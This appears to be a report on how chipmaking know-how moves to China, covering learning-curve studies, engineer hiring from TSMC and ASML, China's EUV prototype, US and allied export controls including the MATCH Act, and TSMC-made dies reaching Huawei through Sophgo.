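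Experience with one generation of memory chip clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven companies that had never made DRAM entered the market successfully around the move to 64-kilobit chips. These findings are encouraging for latecomers, but 1980s memory chips were far simpler to make than current processors.

### Learning at foundries

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a revision of a paper first issued in 2024, applied a similar model to foundries. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers, who reported what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019 and in which country the foundry was. The survey doesn't name the foundries, so the economists treated each country as one company, in effect TSMC for Taiwan and SMIC for China. Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on whose experience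 the model counts:

| Experience counted | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same process | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other processes | 12.4% |
| Also foreign foundries' output of the same process | 22.3% (95% interval 16.4% to 27.9%) |

The estimate rises because of how latecomers set prices. At 90 nm, China entered the market at a lower price than Taiwan and Japan had, and its price then fell slowly. In a model where foundries learn only from themselves, the slow fall implies slow learning. If they can also learn from others, the low starting price looks like the benefit of experience gained in Taiwan and Japan. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule out that Chinese subsidies for early production explain the low price instead, but latecomers in other countries also started at lower prices.

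In the full model, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. Suppose a leader abroad has made 10 million wafers on a process and a newcomer has made none. By a rough estimate, the newcomer starts with the equivalent of 1.4 million wafers of experience, and its costs are about twice the leader's if everything else is equal. After it has made a million wafers, its costs are still about 1.7 times the leader's.

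Knowledge could have crossed borders with hired engineers, through licences, or through shared customers and equipment suppliers. ASML, for example, might improve a machine with TSMC and then sell the improvement to its other customers. Neither study can separate these channels, so neither shows how much hiring contributes. The foundry data also end in 2019, before the United States cut off many of SMIC's suppliers, so SMIC probably learns less from foreign foundries now than the model implies.

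### What a transfer loses

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that learning in chip factories comes from deliberate work to raise yields, not simply from running wafers. They also found that some of the knowledge applies only to the plant where engineers developed the process. A company loses that part when it moves the process, even between its own factories. Intel long dealt with this by copying its development plant in all its other factories, down to the routing of pipes.

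Companies can reduce the loss if both sites cooperate. IBM engineers quoted by Irwin and Klenow described comparing yields between plants in Vermont and Germany in minute detail, so that an improvement at one soon reached the other. TSMC's factory in Arizona is a recent example. Goldberg (2024) noted that it was reportedly on track, although many observers had expected it to fail because learning is so hard to move. TSMC could send its own staff, train American recruits in Taiwan, use the same machines and call the engineers who had developed the process, whereas someone who leaves TSMC for SMIC has none of this support.

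### Hiring from Taiwan

The most widely repeated figure, from the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly, is that more than 3,000 chip engineers had left Taiwan for mainland China by 2019. Analysts at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research put this at nearly a tenth of the island's 40,000 or so engineers in chip research and development. No public register records such moves, so the 3,000 is a journalistic estimate. It is unclear how many of these engineers had worked at TSMC, or how many have since returned to Taiwan.

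Nikkei Asia reported a narrower count in 2020, citing people familiar with the hiring. Wuhan Hongxin, the foundry that later collapsed, and a related company in Jinan had each hired more than 50 former TSMC employees. Hongxin offered some of them two to two and a half times their TSMC pay. A hundred people is few for TSMC, which then had over 50,000 employees and lost about 5% of them a year to ordinary turnover. But a group that has worked together can cover many more process steps than the same number of strangers.

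Taiwan's Investigation Bureau looks for Chinese companies that recruit without permission. One of its officials told Reuters in 2022 that about 100 companies were under investigation. In March 2025 the bureau announced that it had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people in cases involving 11 Chinese companies. It accused one of them, SMIC, of using a company registered in Samoa as cover to open a branch in Taiwan. These numbers depend on the bureau's staff and priorities, and neither they nor the 2022 raids are evidence of theft.

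Most engineers who move break no law. They may use their general skills at a new employer but not specific secrets, though the two are hard to separate in practice. An engineer can hardly forget that a certain etching step fails when the chamber is too cool. Whether that knowledge counts as skill or as a secret depends on how specific it is and how widely the industry knows it. Since 2015, Taiwanese law has also protected engineers by limiting non-compete agreements to two years and requiring employers to pay compensation.

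### Richard Chang, Chiang Shang-yi and Liang Mong-song at SMIC

Richard Chang (Zhang Rujing) had spent 20 years at Texas Instruments, where he helped set up factories in the United States, Italy, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan. After TSMC bought his Taiwanese foundry in 2000, he learned that TSMC didn't intend to build in mainland China, so he resigned and founded SMIC. He recruited hundreds of engineers and built housing and a bilingual school for their families. SMIC began building its Shanghai plant in August 2000 and was making chips there about a year later. By late 2004 it also had a factory in Tianjin, bought from Motorola, and one in Beijing, which was mainland China's first for 300-millimetre wafers.

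Chang's experience was one of several reasons for this speed. SMIC could also buy modern machines freely, it had licensed a process from Chartered, and TSMC accused it of copying much of the rest. His later career is slightly better evidence of what his experience contributed. In 2018 he started another chip company in Qingdao, and it was in production by 2021. He evidently can build and staff a working factory more than once, but the Qingdao plant uses older technology, for which machines and know-how are easy to find.

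Chiang Shang-yi had run TSMC's research and development and been Liang's boss there. He sat on SMIC's board as an outside director from 2016 to 2019, then led Wuhan Hongxin, and returned to SMIC as vice chairman in December 2020. He left after less than a year and has since called joining SMIC a mistake. No new process is publicly credited to him, but that is weak evidence about the value of his knowledge, because he did not run SMIC's process development and the US government put the company on the Entity List within days of his appointment.

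Liang Mong-song is the strongest example of how much one person can matter. More than 20 people followed him to Samsung, where he urged the company to skip 20 nm and go from 28 nm to 14 nm. Samsung began mass production of 14 nm chips about half a year before TSMC. TSMC argued that even if Liang had disclosed no secrets, his advice on which direction to take would have saved Samsung a lot of time and money.

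Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017. The company began volume production at 14 nm two years later and had a 7 nm process by 2022. In December 2020, a letter leaked in which Liang resigned because SMIC had brought in Chiang without consulting him. He wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in three years, and that most companies would have needed ten. He also wrote that he had almost never taken a holiday and had not come to the mainland for a high position or money. He stayed, and SMIC gave him an expensive home and raised his pay to about $1.5 million a year.

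The letter is Liang's own account, written in a dispute over his position. SMIC had made 28 nm chips since 2015 and began work on 14 nm that year with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian institute Imec. China's Big Fund invested in SMIC's new Shanghai plant in 2018. From 2020 Huawei badly needed another supplier because it had lost access to TSMC. Any of these could have sped up SMIC's progress without Liang.

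A comparison with TSMC gives a better idea of the change:

| Process | TSMC's volume production | SMIC's production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16 nm (TSMC) and 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | First chips by 2022, Huawei's phone processors in 2023 | 4 to 5 years |

Under Liang, SMIC did not catch up, but it kept pace through two difficult steps, first to finFETs, in which the transistor's channel stands up like a fin, and then to 7 nm with DUV machines alone. Taiwan's UMC and the American company GlobalFoundries both stopped developing 7 nm processes in 2018, mainly because of the cost. UMC had experienced engineers and access to better machines, so SMIC's persistence owes much to a government willing to pay for it.

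### The Chinese EUV prototype

Former ASML engineers helped China build a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, according to Potkin's December 2025 Reuters investigation, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, which relies largely on unnamed people with knowledge of the project. The team completed the machine in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Two of the sources believed that copying ASML's technology would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

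The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China. China's programme for chip experts working abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some recruits worked under false names. One known recruit is Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work but that their contracts bind them to confidentiality. Potkin could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against the engineers on the project, and the report does not accuse them of taking files.

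Besides experience, the project uses parts from older ASML machines, bought second-hand and sometimes through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. The project's weakest point is the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Small flaws in the mirrors compound. If each of ten mirrors reflected 60% of the light instead of 65%, less than half as much would reach the wafer.

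According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), the prototype had still made no chips in August 2026. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines use at least 250 watts, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long with the weaker source. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

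Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history as a starting point for their own estimate. They point out that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The published forecasts are for different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Potkin's sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
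| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Low and colleagues | EUV machines on a commercial scale | Late 2030s |
| Experts cited by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |

ASML took 18 years to go from its first working prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. At that speed, China would reach the same point in 2043. A date in the late 2030s therefore already assumes that China will be several years faster, which is plausible because its engineers know which technical approach worked. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV leaves China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He has a commercial interest in stressing ASML's lead, but he also mentioned the difficulty of keeping such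 a machine running reliably for years, which former employees can't easily solve.

### How much time experienced people can save

There is good evidence from the early stages of projects that a few people can save a company years. Liang knew which generation Samsung could skip, and the ASML veterans knew how the parts of an EUV machine had to fit together. Such knowledge helps a company avoid approaches that don't work, each of which might take months of trial wafers to test. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

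The opposing view, that no newcomer can carry over a good yield, fits the later stages. A manager knows only part of a process with 1,000 steps, and the plant has to tune the rest on its own machines. The learning studies support this, since they found that a company learned three to seven times as much from its own wafers as from anyone else's. Wuhan Hongxin had both Chiang and a large group of TSMC engineers, but it ran out of money before it could produce anything, so its collapse is not evidence that their knowledge fell short.

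Liang's dates of employment also limit what he could have brought to SMIC. He left TSMC in 2009, years before it developed its 7 nm process, and Samsung in 2015, before it sold 7 nm chips. He could bring experience with finFETs and good judgement about what to try, but he could not have learned TSMC's 7 nm recipes while working there. People who left TSMC after 2018 might have learned them, but SMIC does not publish how many it has hired.

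## What the export rules restrict: machines, technology and people

Unlike trade secret law, export controls restrict what people and companies may send, reveal or repair even if nothing was stolen. For SMIC, the controls began with a single machine. American rules now also cover technical information and some kinds of hands-on help, but they restrict written know-how much more effectively than experience.

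### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. The rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, make, install, operate or repair a product. Process flows, equipment recipes and repair manuals can count as technology, but published information does not.

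The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* defines exporting to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", whether by ship or by email, and revealing technology to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export". Under the rules, it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If exporting a chipmaking recipe to China requires a licence, a factory in Arizona generally needs one before showing the recipe to a Chinese engineer on its staff.

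According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, technology can pass from one person to another through spoken or written exchanges, in the United States or abroad, so a conversation can need a licence. Technology can also pass through any inspection of an item that reveals how it works.

US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*. An engineer born in Shanghai who works in an American factory therefore needs a licence to read the recipe only if they have none of these statuses. An engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

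The university's guide also notes that a foreign person in the United States needs no licence just to operate a controlled machine. An engineer can spend years learning how an etching chamber behaves, as long as nobody discloses controlled technology to them. In practice, it is hard to learn how the machine behaves without also learning controlled technology.

### The blocked EUV sale

In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML for $120 million. ASML needed a Dutch licence to export it because EUV machines were already on the common list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. American officials pressed the Dutch to stop the sale. In 2019 the Dutch government chose not to renew ASML's licence, and SMIC never received the machine.

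The United States had little choice but to work through the Dutch government, because American law normally covers a foreign-made product on its way to China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had checked ASML's machine against this threshold and found its American content too low. Many later American rules are attempts to get around that limit.

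### SMIC on the Entity List

The US Bureau of Industry and Security put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. Since then, anyone, in any country, has needed a licence to send them items covered by US export law. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) sets a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. Officials judge applications for other items case by case.

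SMIC was mostly making much older chips at the time. A Commerce official called the 10 nm limit a "forward-looking technology redline" and said that SMIC would certainly need an American tool to make chips below it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). SMIC had a 7 nm process less than two years later.

The words "uniquely required" help explain why the listing did not prevent this. The law firm Hughes Hubbard points out in *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* that the rule does not specify which items qualify. An EUV machine clearly qualifies, but a foundry can use the same DUV scanner, etcher or inspection tool for 28 nm and 7 nm chips, so a supplier could argue that few of its machines were unique to the finer process.

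The Bureau of Industry and Security cited military grounds for the listing: China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies are expected to support the armed forces, and "evidence of activities" between SMIC and organisations in the country's military industry. It did not publish the evidence. A committee of officials from several departments can list a company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to national security, a far lower standard than proof in court. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

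The same notice lists Tianjin University, along with several people and companies connected with it, over the alleged theft of trade secrets from two American chipmakers. It makes no such claim against SMIC, although 11 years earlier a California jury had found SMIC liable for misusing TSMC's trade secrets. SMIC's listing is therefore not evidence of where its processes came from.

SMIC responded to the first restrictions in September 2020 by saying that it made chips only for civilian and commercial customers and had no relationship with the Chinese military. Beijing accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. In December 2020 the Pentagon went further than BIS and named SMIC as a company that China's military owned or controlled, which barred Americans from investing in it.

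In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States accused SMIC of providing chipmaking tools to Iran's military. The accusation came more than five years after the Entity List decision, and no court has ruled on it. If the tools were American, sending them from China to Iran would need an American licence.

### The October 2022 rules

In October 2022 BIS moved from restricting particular companies to restricting a kind of factory. ArentFox Schiff (2022), a law firm, lists three thresholds for an advanced plant in China, any one of which is enough:

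| Type of chip | What makes the plant advanced |
|---|---|
| Logic | A process of 16/14 nm or finer, or transistors that are not flat, such as finFETs |
| NAND (flash storage) | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM | A half-pitch of 18 nm or less |

The limit for logic chips was stricter than the 10 nm limit of 2020, and it covered a process that SMIC had been running since 2019. Even an ordinary machine needed a licence if the exporter knew that it would go into a factory making such chips. But a company can own advanced and older plants side by side, and an exporter who ships to the older plant has to trust the buyer not to move the machine to the advanced one.

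BIS justified the controls by citing the military uses of computing. The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a later rule that restates the reasons, says that AI improves the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics. It also mentions electronic warfare, radar and jamming. This reasoning applies whether or not a particular foundry has links to the army.

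The new restriction on know-how applies to people. "US persons" need a licence to deliver certain items to advanced Chinese plants or to service equipment there, even for foreign items that American law would not otherwise cover. The term includes American citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, anyone in the United States, and American companies. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

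### Foreign-made machines and the direct product rule

Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can also cover goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the chips they make can fall under the rule. Each version of the rule covers particular products and particular buyers or destinations. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed a version at Huawei, which ended Huawei's orders at TSMC. In October 2022 BIS extended licence requirements on foreign-made items to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

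In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to ASML's older immersion machines on the basis of their American content. US export rules usually cover a foreign machine on this basis only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. A €50 million Dutch machine with €8 million of these parts, or 16%, would fall below that threshold. BIS lowered the threshold to zero for certain machines going to advanced Chinese plants, so a single controlled American part was enough for the rules to apply. It made an exception for countries that controlled the same machines themselves.

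The 2023 rule also relaxed the restriction on US persons. Individuals no longer need a licence under this restriction if they work for a company headquartered in the United States or in a listed friendly country, such as the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan. ASML's American engineers could therefore return to Chinese plants.

BIS announced its last big expansion of the equipment controls on 2 December 2024. It added 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory to the controls, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, including Richard Chang's company in Qingdao. Two new versions of the direct product rule covered foreign-made chipmaking equipment. One applied to listed equipment bound for China, and the other to a wider range of goods for certain companies, including parts of SMIC. Equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan was exempt, but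 equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia was not. Because of the exemption, Washington depended on Dutch and Japanese law to restrict the machines that SMIC would find hardest to replace.

The Trump administration has changed the rules for equipment less than those for AI processors. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This would have kept listed companies from using such subsidiaries to get around the restrictions, but a trade truce with Beijing suspended the change from that November for at least a year. The newest American rule, dated 19 November 2026, deals mainly with remote access to AI processors and with the checks that foundries must make on designers. It also keeps the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule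 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Dutch and Japanese controls

In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls with the American ones. Both countries' rules require a licence to export listed machines to most of the world, without naming China, and ministers decide which applications to refuse.

In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch rules took effect that September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. In September 2024 the Dutch government added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for permission to sell them. The Dutch government added further controls on measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

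These rules mostly govern new sales. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, including models they can no longer sell there, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The difference affects both the Chinese plants' yields and the toolmakers' revenue. Servicing provides as much as 25% of a company's income, according to ChinaTalk.

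### Taiwan's list and the Nanjing plant

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, along with about 600 other organisations from several countries. Taiwanese companies now need government approval before they export strategic high-tech goods or technology to either company. US rules had already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so the change probably matters more to the smaller Taiwanese companies that supply equipment and materials or build factories. Many breaches currently carry only a fine, but the government plans to make them crimes.

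TSMC also has a plant in Nanjing, China, that makes 28 nm and 16 nm chips. The 16 nm process makes it an advanced plant under the American definition. For several years it could receive American equipment and parts under a general authorisation. BIS ended that authorisation on 31 December 2025 and replaced it with a licence for 2026, under which TSMC's suppliers don't have to apply for each shipment. The licence keeps the plant running, but Washington can now decide each year whether it may continue.

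### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon force a decision on servicing. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press allied countries to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, and would apply American law to their companies if they refused. Members introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have banned DUV machines from all of China, named five Chinese chip companies and given allies 150 days to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

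The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time. Within 90 days, US agencies would identify equipment that no Chinese company makes in large volume at comparable quality. They would then negotiate with the countries that supply it. After 240 days, or 300 with an extension, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to any supplier country without equivalent rules. A foreign machine could fall under US law if it contained even one controlled US part.

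The committee's definition of servicing comes unusually close to describing unwritten know-how. It covers in-person or remote calibration and repair, as well as training, troubleshooting, "process adjustments" and the transfer of best practices for maintenance. Existing foreign-owned plants, such as TSMC's in Nanjing, would be exempt.

The bill's sponsors have two main complaints about the present rules. Senator Pete Ricketts said that Beijing uses front companies to get around controls on named organisations, and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than competitors in allied countries (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The bill addresses the first complaint by defining restricted plants to include any plant that makes advanced chips and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment.

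According to ChinaTalk, a ban on servicing would probably not stop China's advanced plants. Most of the service engineers there are Chinese, and a foundry could hire them if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. Parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography machines, and it is unclear whether Japanese and American makers of light sources could still deliver parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year, but nobody has tested this.

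The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill and insists that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December 2026. The European Commission wants allies to consult each other and agree on such controls (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). As it stood in October, the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Beijing has denounced the bill and two related chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

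Allies have clashed over export rules before. In 1982 Ronald Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the comparison only partly fits, because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and they already accept some American authority over chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk also describes the bill as close to permanent, but the committee's text would expire after five years.

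The MATCH Act was not yet law on 8 December 2026. That day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes a softened version of the act, and the House could vote on the bill within the week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies can currently sell to China.

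### An engineer emails a recipe

If an engineer in Oregon emails SMIC a recipe for an American etching machine, the email is an export. SMIC is on the Entity List, so the engineer needs a licence even if the recipe is fairly ordinary. This applies whether the engineer wrote the recipe or stole it. If the engineer instead gives the recipe to a Chinese citizen working in the same Oregon factory, the deemed export rules apply, and whether a licence is needed depends on the type of technology.

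American law covers less if the engineer works for TSMC in Hsinchu. Technology of American origin remains under US law wherever it goes, but a recipe that TSMC's staff developed in Taiwan is foreign technology. It generally falls under US law only if it contains enough controlled American technology or derives from it in a way that one of the direct product rules covers. Having been developed on American machines does not by itself determine whether US law applies to the recipe. Taiwan's laws on trade secrets and core technologies are the more obvious basis for a prosecution. Taiwan has also put SMIC on its export control list, so sending it controlled technology requires an export permit.

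### A US citizen tunes a tool in an advanced Chinese plant

Whether an American needs a licence to service chipmaking tools depends mainly on who employs them and where the tools come from. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the current text of the rule, requires a licence for servicing foreign tools in an advanced plant that belongs to a Chinese company. An American employed by SMIC therefore needs a licence to tune a Japanese etcher at such a plant, and BIS will normally refuse it.

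The rule does not apply if the same person does the same work for Tokyo Electron, because that company has its headquarters in Japan. A freelancer may work for both and needs a licence only for the SMIC work. The exemption makes sense as a concession to allies, but it means that an American's work to improve the same Chinese factory's yield can be legal or illegal depending on who pays for it.

The rule on US persons does not apply if the tool is American, because it covers only items outside the rest of US export law. Instead, the Entity List and the limits on advanced plants would apply to any parts, software or technology that the engineer supplies. US law also forbids anyone from servicing an item they know was exported illegally. The MATCH Act's committee text directs officials to clarify how that prohibition applies to servicing, which suggests that its reach is currently uncertain.

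### A Dutch firm services an older DUV machine

ASML is not a US person, and its American staff are exempt while they work for it. If the machine was already in the plant when the Dutch controls began, ASML has no new machine export that needs a license. ASML's local engineers can therefore continue routine servicing, even at a plant that makes 7 nm chips.

Whether a repair needs a licence can depend on the parts used. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV machines in San Diego, and sending a replacement to SMIC would need an American licence. Dutch rules can also require licences for software and technology connected with the listed machines. The existing ban on overlay upgrades would still apply, but repairing a worn stage to restore the machine's original accuracy may be allowed. The distinction between upgrades and repairs is hard to apply to a machine that drifts out of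 adjustment every week. The committee version of the MATCH Act would require a licence for both.

### A Taiwanese engineer takes a job at SMIC

No American export rule bars an engineer with only Taiwanese citizenship from taking a job at SMIC. Taiwan restricts recruitment by Chinese companies and punishes the theft of secrets. SMIC is on Taiwan's export list, but that does not make working for the company an export.

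Many Taiwanese engineers have studied or worked in the United States, and some hold green cards, which makes them US persons. SMIC is not an exempt employer. The rule for chip plants covers delivering items, authorising or helping with deliveries, and servicing equipment. The weapons rule in the eCFR bars US persons from performing "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist a weapons programme, but BIS did not use this wording for chip plants. A green-card holder who repairs SMIC's machines clearly needs a licence, while one who only helps to decide which process SMIC should develop next may not need one. The uncertainty can still deter engineers, because they risk prosecution if they guess wrong.

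The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treated applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad as a release of technology. The current definition, which BIS adopted in 2016, no longer lists this. An engineer who explains American technology to colleagues at SMIC still releases it, because a spoken exchange is enough. If the engineer silently uses the technology to make a better decision, that is harder to fit into the definition and even harder to detect.

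These export rules do not cover experience an engineer gained at TSMC in Taiwan if it contains no American technology or protected secret. If a Taiwanese engineer without a green card gave SMIC the kind of advice that Liang Mong-song gave Samsung, none of them would clearly apply.

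## How TSMC-made chips reached Huawei, and the foundry rules that followed

In 2024, Huawei was selling AI processors that contained TSMC dies, although TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020 and American rules by then covered even a conversation about an etching recipe. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the dies as its own, and TSMC had made and delivered them. Nobody had needed to steal a file or hire an engineer.

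### The die in the Ascend 910B

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B, then one of Huawei's main AI processors, and found a logic die made by TSMC. Outside analysts had generally credited SMIC with making the 910B. TechInsights told TSMC about the finding before it became public, and TSMC reported it to the US Commerce Department. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

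Huawei had bought large numbers of chips from TSMC before the 2020 deadline, so the die could have been old stock. But the 910B is a later design than the Ascend 910 that TSMC had openly made for Huawei. Reuters then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had halted shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines and a longstanding buyer of TSMC's advanced chips.

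Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It said that it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this.

The evidence that TSMC made the dies is strong, because it rests on a physical examination and TSMC reported the matter to the US government. The evidence against Sophgo is weaker. TSMC knows who ordered each design, so a match with its records would be hard to dispute, but public reports of the match rely on unnamed sources. Nobody has published an account of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei. Sophgo might have ordered them on Huawei's behalf, or sold them to a trader who passed them on.

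In November 2024, according to Reuters, the US Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nm or finer to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List as one of 16 organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore. No court has ruled on Sophgo's conduct.

### How many dies TSMC made

Published estimates range from 2 million to about 3 million dies. Citing government sources, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million. A month later Reuters reported an estimate of nearly 3 million from Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, without explaining how he reached it. SemiAnalysis later gave 2.9 million.

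SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which allows a rough check of the published die estimates. At $10,000 a wafer, a typical price for that process, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. The 910B's die measures about 665 square millimetres, so each wafer holds about 80 dies, for a total of 4 million. The simple yield formula gives 51% working dies at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 72% at 0.05. That makes between 2.0 million and 2.9 million good dies, the same range as the published estimates. The check is not fully independent, since SemiAnalysis may have calculated the $500 million from its own die count.

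Dies must also be packaged to become processors. The Ascend 910B uses one die, and its successor, the 910C, joins two in a single package. Industry sources told Allen that about three quarters of 910Cs survived packaging. If Huawei used all the dies for the 910C, 2 million would yield 750,000 working processors and 2.9 million would yield nearly 1.1 million.

### The penalty that TSMC might face

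In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so $500 million in illegal sales could bring a penalty of $1 billion, about two days of TSMC's current revenue. Penalties that large are rare. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, agreed to pay about $1.19 billion in 2017, and Seagate, a maker of disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 for selling drives to Huawei.

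No penalty or settlement is publicly known as of early December 2026. The government generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so shipments from 2024 could still lead to a case against TSMC in 2029.

The legal dispute would probably depend on what TSMC knew. The direct product rule aimed at Huawei applies when a manufacturer has "knowledge" that Huawei is involved in the transaction. In export law, this includes being aware that Huawei's involvement is highly probable, which officials can infer if a company ignored obvious warnings. TSMC can point out that it reported the matter and cooperated, and that a customer deceived it. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made a die designed for AI for any company based in China, given the risk that it would end up with Huawei. The objection to making such a die for a Chinese company doesn't depend on Huawei's involvement,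 because selling the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China has required a licence since October 2022.

### Chips without know-how

Huawei already had the design of the die but lacked a factory that could make it in large numbers. The Sophgo orders gave it finished dies from TSMC. The recipes and the engineers stayed at TSMC, so the dies could do little to raise SMIC's yield.

A foundry does share some information with its customers, who need its design kit and receive test results for their own wafers. But Huawei had designed 7 nm chips with TSMC until 2020, so it probably learned little new.

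The orders mainly gave Huawei computing power and time. Huawei could sell AI processors before SMIC was able to make enough of them, and Chinese developers could begin adapting their software to Ascend. The orders also freed capacity that SMIC could use for phone processors. If only 30% of SMIC's dies of this size worked, it would have needed about 120,000 wafers to make 2.9 million working ones. But SMIC's engineers missed the practice of making those wafers, which may have slowed the company's learning a little.

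### What a foundry can check

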